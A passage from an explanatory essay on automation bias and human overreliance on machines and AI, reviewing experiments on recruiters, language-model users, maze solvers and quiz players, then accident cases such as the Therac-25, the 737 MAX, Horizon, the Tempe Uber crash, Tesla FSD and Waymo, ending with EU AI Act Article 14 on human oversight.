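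A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task a machine took over. More automation improved routine performance, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action, as a valve controller does. The analysis compared degrees of automation, so it does not show what happens when the same system becomes more reliable.

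Making automation less reliable does not solve the problem of monitoring it. Simkute and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers could not effectively monitor an unreliable aid and detected conflicts between aircraft better without it. They also cite evidence that opacity makes monitoring harder, because operators who can't follow a system struggle to anticipate when they will have to take over.

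### Recruiters with better and worse assistants

The economics of checking can even make a better machine produce worse decisions. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, shows this with a model of a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good. A machine gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a describes how precise the machine is. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

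s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)).

The recruiter can also study the application, which always reveals the truth but takes effort C. This is worth doing only if the risk of error without it is greater than C. Suppose C is a tenth of the value of a correct decision, so the recruiter accepts the machine's verdict whenever it is at least 90% likely to be right. The model then gives the following results.

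| Accuracy of the machine alone | Applications the recruiter studies | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |

Replacing the 75% machine with the 85% one increases the number of wrong decisions by more than half, because the recruiter studies far fewer applications. An even better machine reduces the errors again. The recruiter acts rationally in every case, but the employer, who does not have to study the applications, might prefer the worse machine.

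Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 applications for a software job. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, and the recruiters had to pick those with strong mathematics skills. Some recruiters had no assistance, while others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time and were told its accuracy. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Dell'Acqua also reports that they assessed candidates less accurately, and that experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

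The evidence for reduced effort is better than the evidence for reduced accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters made the right interview decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-percentage-point gap between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a finer measure that included the recruiters' confidence, and then barely. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes", so the wording may have caused part of the effect.

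Collins also notes that recruiters who always followed the better AI would have been right 85% of the time. Overruling it lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points, so on this task they arguably trusted it too little. The model predicts otherwise because it assumes that a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer, but the unaided recruiters were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Reduced checking does harm only if the people checking can recognise the machine's errors. Plant engineers may well be able to recognise a wrong valve setting, but this experiment doesn't show whether they can.

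### Judging a system by a few answers

People who use a general-purpose system also have to decide which tasks to give it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from answers they have seen. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 test tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

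They explain why a more capable model can do worse in use. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries the first soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who sees the second solve a hard calculus problem may assume that it can do all mathematics. If that user gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, it gets a third wrong.

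Real models had gaps of this sort. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. It correctly identified one football player's position after a series of swaps, but not a teammate's position in an almost identical question. People who saw the model's correct answer in each pair became more confident that it would also answer the other question correctly.

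The researchers then scored eight models by how well their performance matched people's expectations. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the probability that a person gives it of being correct, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged this over many questions and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. With equal weights, which suit a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. For a user who demands 99% confidence, α is 99, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The small model Alpaca came first with 0.392.

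This reversal fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The scores differ by little more than 0.01 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain some of the difference. The researchers also estimated people's beliefs with a separate language model they had trained on the survey. Each belief followed a single observed answer, whereas people who work with a system for months see many more. The models are also old, so the results don't show whether today's models fail in more predictable places.

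### A visible flaw that people overlooked

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, on whether showing people how a model works helps them judge when to trust it. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions. Any difference in behaviour therefore came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

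People who were shown the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-fact model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced both far too high. People who saw the model's weights could have worked out why, but they corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. For the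 two-bathroom apartment, people with no model made better estimates than people with one.

Judging from the later experiments, the weights had probably taken up attention that people needed to notice the odd number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants on screen that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the transparent model almost vanished.

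This result contradicts an assumption in the earlier example of the two controllers, that operators catch more errors when they can read the rules. But it should not be applied unchanged to the plant, because the participants were members of the public who had a few minutes to learn the model, and most earned a flat $2.50 regardless of their answers. Engineers who read a controller's rules before installation have weeks, and they look for faults rather than estimate a price. Transparency may help them greatly and still distract the operator on the night shift, whom a plain warning that the readings are unusual might help more than a view of the rules.

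### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was usually much more accurate than the people in the many earlier experiments that had seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI and its explanations 74.6%. Anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy in such a test, whether or not it helps them recognise the AI's errors.

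Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

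On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people were shown the AI's confidence score alone, and 88% when an explanation was added. Explanations did not significantly improve results on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Even explanations written by a human expert did not improve the overall results.

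On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw several obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less. Participants received the correct answer after each review, but many operators never get that feedback.

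*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found conditions in which explanations do help. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line from the start to the exit it recommended. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

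In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker. When the explanation instead listed the moves in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace the path themselves, and overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent.

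Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, much as Dell'Acqua's recruiter does. This would explain Bansal's results, because highlighted words save little work for someone who still has to read the review to know whether they are representative. It also suggests that an explanation such as "I am closing valve 12 because the backup vent is open" would help the plant operator more than a chart of which sensors most influenced the network, because it states a fact the operator can confirm in seconds, while the chart gives the operator nothing to confirm. The maze is a favourable case, however, because a line through a wall proves that the AI is wrong. The researchers made sure that every explanation of wrong advice contained such proof, but few real explanations do.

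Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried this by asking for a decision first, by delaying the AI's answer, or by showing it only on request. These "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people also accepted correct advice less often. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

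In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote answers to employees' questions from company documents, with help from a language model that sometimes made things up. Forcing functions improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from invented content. With only 272 tasks in total, the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction. Some participants who had already written a correct answer added the model's text to it, even where the two conflicted.

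### Fluent answers and hidden doubts

By default, language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which may hide information that would help users. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared what models' internal probabilities indicated about their answers with what users could tell from reading the answers. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions from academic tests and trivia collections, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

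The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the same measure used earlier for pump failures, where 0.5 means guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The internal probabilities were therefore a fairly good signal of when the models were likely to be wrong, but readers got very little of that information from the explanations.

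Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at judging them. Their average score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence stating how sure the model was, a difference too small to matter. People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were more accurate.

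That improvement did not lead to better answers. On the academic questions, participants also chose their own answers and were right about as often as the model. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can find a better one or is allowed to stop. A plant operator who can shut a process down safely is in a better position than someone who must pick one of four answers.

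Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers to the academic questions, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only about half the time. Participants who expected a model to perform as it usually did would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions less easily explains why participants had difficulty telling good answers from bad ones.

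### Experts who could silence the machine

Participants in most of these experiments were unfamiliar with the task, the system or both. But in *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players, who competed in nine teams over 24 matches. Before each round, teams chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. In one part of the game, an AI could answer on its own unless the team muted it. In the other, the team gave its own answer, then saw the AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before choosing a final answer.

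Across 1,440 decisions of the second kind, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers, which nobody could have done reliably, would have given 77.6%. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of cases where this could have happened, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. When the AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds.

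These are the best results for human judgement in any of the experiments, and they show that overreliance is not inevitable. But the 1.7% excludes about half of all cases, in which the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it. In those cases the team nearly always took an AI's answer, which was wrong more than a quarter of the time. The team lost nothing by doing this in a quiz, but a plant operator who has no opinion and accepts a wrong setting has overrelied on the controller by any useful definition.

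Agreement from an AI misled the players more than anything else. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team ignored the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Confidence scores helped little, and players who relied on them to choose an answer were right only 52.3% of the time. Gor and colleagues also found that players trusted explanations that quoted the question or resembled its wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer.

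The muting decisions most resemble an operator's choice of whether to leave a controller switched on. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. But they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time. In 73% of cases they muted too late, usually after the AI had lost them points, and in the rest they muted about ten questions too early on average.

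Above all, the players had many errors to learn from, since nearly 30% of the AIs' unprompted answers were wrong and the players saw the result within seconds. They could form an accurate picture of each AI in an afternoon. A plant operator can likewise get to know a controller that errs once a shift, but would need years to get to know one that fails once in 10,000 decisions. The experiment offers no evidence about controllers that fail so rarely.

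### Losing faith after one mistake

People can also trust a system too little. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called excessive use of automation "misuse" and insufficient use "disuse". Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues later named one form of disuse "algorithm aversion". They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its predictions.

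Vafa and colleagues found a related asymmetry in their survey. Their fitted model predicted that people would change their minds about a second question 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer, but 32% after a right one. They did not compare this with how people react to human mistakes.

Aversion can be as harmful as complacency. If the plant's old rules err five times as often as the network, an operator who returns to them after the network's first error has made a mistake, unless that error reveals a danger worse than all the others. Dell'Acqua's model implies that people who underrate a machine make better decisions, but this again assumes that their own checks never fail.

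Aversion and complacency can occur in the same person at different times. An operator may stop checking a controller during a long run without visible errors, then refuse to use it after a dramatic error. Researchers who study overreliance often design their experiments to keep aversion from interfering. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the unusual apartments last because people trust a model less once they have seen it err, and Vasconcelos and colleagues gave no feedback during the main part of their maze task. Their results therefore apply best to systems whose errors are rare or take a long time to notice. People may be more cautious when errors are immediately visible, as in the quiz.

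In seven studies with about 2,500 members of the public, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people value interpretable AI, particularly when the stakes are high. When they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, and did so more strongly when the stakes were high. The studies measured attitudes to hypothetical systems, so they do not show how closely anyone would watch a real one. But they do suggest that the public will put up little resistance to a black box if it is more accurate.

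### AI compared with an ordinary program

The safety engineer fears that operators will trust the network more than they would trust readable software with the same record. To test this, researchers would have to give people a learned system and an ordinary program that make the same errors. None of the experiments described here did so. Dell'Acqua varied accuracy, while Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation. Researchers have also compared trust in algorithms with trust in people, but that comparison doesn't test whether people trust a learned system more than an ordinary program.

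The apartment experiments come closest to isolating the effect of opacity, because the transparent and black-box models made practically the same predictions. On ordinary cases, people followed both models about equally. On the most unusual case, they relied more on the transparent model, the opposite of what the engineer fears. However, both models were simple linear formulas, and neither had a long record of success that could have made people complacent.

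Simkute and colleagues describe a comparison of programmers using GitHub Copilot, which writes whole blocks of code, with programmers using ordinary autocomplete. Those with Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often and were no faster when they did finish, partly because they tried approaches that failed while debugging code they had not written. The comparison measured performance rather than trust. Copilot's suggestions were also longer as well as less predictable, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from opacity and how much from having more to check.

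## Deployed systems and accident reports

Accident records can't make up for that missing experiment, but they do show that people were overtrusting ordinary programs long before controllers were learned.

### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Only eleven of the machines went into service. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, some fatal.

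AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, modified it, and wrote to customers that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". A few months later, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns. Hospital staff considered many explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad, but because of AECL's letter they did not believe that the machine could have overdosed her.

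By March 1986, a hospital in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25. That month, an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, corrected the letter and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. It often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into use, and within days it fatally overdosed another patient.

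The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. Leveson and Turner describe the cause as a race condition. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction typed during that time, which left one part of the machine set for X-rays and another for electrons. Only a practiced operator typed fast enough to trigger it. A physicist in Chicago later found the same fault in the Therac-20, where the interlocks prevented lethal overdoses and the fault had only been blowing fuses whenever new students used the machine.

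By the 3/n rule, treating 500 patients safely rules out only overdose rates above about 0.6% per patient. Staff had no better evidence of their own because AECL refused to let users see the source code, which made the Therac-25 a black box to them even though its program was conventional. Once Hager had reproduced the fault, AECL could explain it step by step, which it could not have done with a neural network. Even so, a different software fault caused another overdose in Yakima in 1987. AECL then added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software does. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reported in *The Therac-25* that many people still believed software doesn't fail, and that designers were still replacing hardware backups with software.

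### The 737 MAX and an assumption about pilots

Boeing left MCAS, a faulty program on the 737 MAX, out of the pilots' manuals, so pilots could hardly have overtrusted it. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS to respond by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. On each flight, MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise a familiar problem with the tail and correct it within seconds.

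In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed another 157. Investigators traced the cause mainly through the flight recorders, which had stored the two sensors' conflicting readings and every movement of the tail. They also learned that another crew had encountered the same fault in the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely.

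MCAS did what its specification required. The mistakes were in the specification, as with the blocked pipe at the chemical plant, and in Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the cockpit alarms that a failed sensor sets off at once. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and can't push the nose down repeatedly.

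### Horizon in court

In 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to make up any money that Horizon showed as missing. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people based on Horizon's figures. Some went to prison and many lost their savings. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

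English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The evidence was in Fujitsu's records, which subpostmasters couldn't see, and the Post Office's helpline staff often told callers that nobody else was having the problem. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had many faults. If a user pressed Enter several times at a screen that seemed frozen, one fault could record the same cash delivery more than once, making the branch appear to have lost the difference. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

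The faults came out when 555 subpostmasters sued and expert witnesses examined Fujitsu's internal log of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

The subpostmasters, who used Horizon every day, were the first to doubt it, while the managers, lawyers and judges who trusted it had never balanced a till with it. Experiments on operators would miss this kind of overtrust, because it depends on who has access to the records and whose testimony is believed. Horizon's readable code did not protect the subpostmasters, because nobody on their side could read it. If Horizon had been a neural network, the experts' work would have been harder, but a log of known errors would have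 been just as useful.

### The death in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had learned perception and a human operator in the driving seat. Besides the problem of changing labels described earlier, the system was not designed to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian or to brake to avoid an imminent collision, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). Uber relied on the operator to do both.

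The operator was looking at her phone and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency.

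Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to that order. The car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble. Green argues that this made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so the company that designed the job deserves more of the blame. The 72 trips were also poor evidence of safety, since by the 3/n rule they exclude only failure rates above about 4% per trip.

The operator overrelied on the car, because she stopped watching it, but it is less clear whether she also overtrusted it. She may have looked at her phone out of boredom while knowing that the car was a prototype. If so, a more honest account of the car's reliability would not have helped, but a second operator or a camera that checked where she was looking might have.

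### Tesla's change from rules to a network

Tesla sells two systems that steer, brake and accelerate but require the driver to supervise at all times. Autopilot mainly keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles junctions and city streets. In early versions of FSD, neural networks found lanes, vehicles and signs in the camera images, but hand-written code made most of the driving decisions, so an engineer could find the code that dealt with a red light. With version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of the city-driving code with a single network trained on millions of video clips. Karpathy had predicted this kind of replacement in *Software 2.0*.

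The most thorough US investigation covered Autopilot and ended in April 2024, so it mostly reflects the older design. The vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and blamed Tesla's weak methods of keeping drivers attentive. According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 crashes had at least five seconds to avoid the hazard but did not brake or steer in time.

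Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023 and updated their software to require more attention from drivers. NHTSA then counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When its testers covered the camera that monitors the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began. The agency opened a further inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

Two later investigations concern FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust. Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras, with software that is supposed to detect when their view is poor. In these crashes, that software gave no warning until immediately before impact, if at all, and FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since improved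 the software, but by its own analysis the new version might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, the stage that can lead to a recall.

In those crashes, the learned system was failing and the warning system did not detect the failure. But the fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so it can't be evidence that replacing the hand-written rules made FSD more dangerous.

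The other investigation began in October 2025 with 58 reports of cars that broke traffic laws while FSD was engaged, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Some cars drove through red lights, in several cases after stopping correctly, and others moved into oncoming lanes. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA asks whether some of these manoeuvres happen too suddenly for a driver to prevent them. If they do, even a driver with perfectly calibrated trust could not supervise the system safely. It is also hard to search a fleet's records for a particular kind of mistake. By January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to read by hand, because a keyword search for possible violations mostly returned unrelated incidents, as NHTSA (2026) noted when it extended the company's deadline.

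Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths in November 2026. In October, NHTSA began examining a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones.

### What a crash report can prove

Early accounts of a crash can overstate or understate the role of driver assistance. In June 2026 a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The following month, Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. In August a Tesla in New Jersey crossed a grass median and killed an oncoming driver. The police said the driver of the Tesla had lost control, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car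 crossed a median*, found that Tesla's report to NHTSA listed its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

That entry doesn't establish the cause either. Manufacturers must report a fatal crash if driver assistance was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the driver may have taken over and then made a mistake. Tesla also asks NHTSA to withhold many details as confidential, which makes the cause hard for outsiders to judge.

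A good investigation can establish that a mechanism exists. The Tempe crash shows that a supervisor can stop watching an automated car and that someone can die as a result. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody writes a report on the trips in which an inattentive driver got home safely or an attentive one took over in time. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) counts nearly 50 special NHTSA investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. That total depends partly on which crashes NHTSA chooses to investigate, and how alarming it is depends on how many Teslas are on the road.

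These reports also cannot show that opacity caused the overreliance, because no accident provides a matched comparison between an opaque controller and a readable one. Drivers can't read the code of an ordinary cruise control either, and they might have stopped watching a car with readable rules after the same number of uneventful trips.

### Company crash rates and their comparison groups

Crash rates account for the trips missing from accident reports by dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven, but they can mislead if the two groups being compared differ. Tesla's executives have said that FSD is ten times safer than a human driver. Two US senators, drawing on a Reuters investigation, listed the problems with this comparison in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026). For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag went off, but it compared them with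 all crashes nationally in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which were less severe.

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla's tenfold safety advantage fell to roughly threefold when Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan compared airbag crashes in both groups. Tesla's method compares airbag crashes in its fleet with tow-away crashes among human drivers. As a hypothetical example, if human drivers have 100 tow-away crashes over some distance, 30 of which set off an airbag, a fleet with 10 airbag crashes over the same distance looks ten times safer by Tesla's method but only three times safer when both groups count airbag crashes.

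Even that figure is too favourable, because the average Tesla was 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. Tesla also counted a crash against FSD only if the system had been active in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over six seconds before a collision because FSD had put the car in danger, Tesla would count the crash as one without FSD. A severe crash may also go uncounted if it destroys the equipment that reports it.

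The crash record also reflects FSD and its driver together. If an attentive driver prevents nine out of ten crashes, a low crash rate is partly due to the driver. Drivers who take the rate as a measure of the software alone, and so pay less attention, will raise the rate.

### Waymo as the best case

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driving seat, so their safety record can't be credited to a human driver. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles of driverless travel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They compared the taxis with human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, and adjusted the human crash rates because drivers often don't report minor crashes. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

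Waymo's own staff did the study, and serious crashes are so rare that the 85% figure rests on a handful of them. The study also can't settle whether the taxis cause fewer deaths, which by Kalra and Paddock's calculation would take 275 million miles, several times what it covered. A separate study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo used liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, the taxis led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. These comparisons are much better than Tesla's, and differences this large would be hard to explain by details of the method. Waymo's record is the best evidence that a largely learned controller can be safer on average than the people it replaces.

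Waymo's safety record is weaker evidence that an opaque network can be safe by itself, because the cars combine learned components with lidar, radar, detailed maps and other engineered safeguards, and staff can advise a car remotely when its software is uncertain. The studies don't show how much each of these contributes to safety. They also compare the cars with human drivers, so they don't show whether a more readable controller would have done as well.

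The taxis have also failed in ways that few human drivers would. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle when a Waymo car hit the pickup. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which had wrongly predicted how a vehicle facing that way would move. Waymo recalled 444 cars to correct it. It issued further recalls after a car drove into a utility pole in 2024, after cars collided with gates and chains, and, in December 2025, after cars passed school buses that had stopped for children.

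A system can have a much lower crash rate and still make a series of bizarre errors, as in the earlier example of the two controllers. Waymo's bizarre errors haven't been frequent or harmful enough to cancel its advantage. But crash rates leave out some kinds of harm. The senators' letter cites a report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers on their way to a shooting in 2026, which would not count as a crash.

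### With a supervisor and without one

Overtrust affects a supervised car and a driverless one differently. FSD relies on a driver to catch its mistakes, so it becomes more dangerous when the driver believes it needs less watching. A Waymo passenger can fall asleep without making the car any less safe. The people who might overtrust a Waymo are the company's managers, investors and regulators, who decide where it may drive and how fast the fleet grows. They have time to study its record, but their mistakes affect every car.

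Removing the supervisor therefore solves one problem only if the system is good enough to operate without supervision. The Tempe car was not good enough, and Uber could not safely test it without an attentive person on board.

A machine can also supervise a person. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It levels the wings and pulls up hard, a response that any pilot can understand, and it acts only after a pilot normally would have. It contains no machine learning and has saved 13 pilots. Machines don't get bored, so they are better suited than people to waiting for a rare emergency. Hobbs and Li propose the same arrangement for a neural network, much like the guard described earlier. Pilots' trust in such a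 system is fragile, though. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

### What the law asks of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

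Awareness is the weakest of these demands. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew that their assistant made mistakes, and the operator in Tempe had the job of watching for errors. The duties to make intervention possible are more useful, if the overseer has enough time and some way to recognise an error. Article 14 leaves the details to developers and technical standards, so a company could comply with the wording by providing a stop button and a training course.

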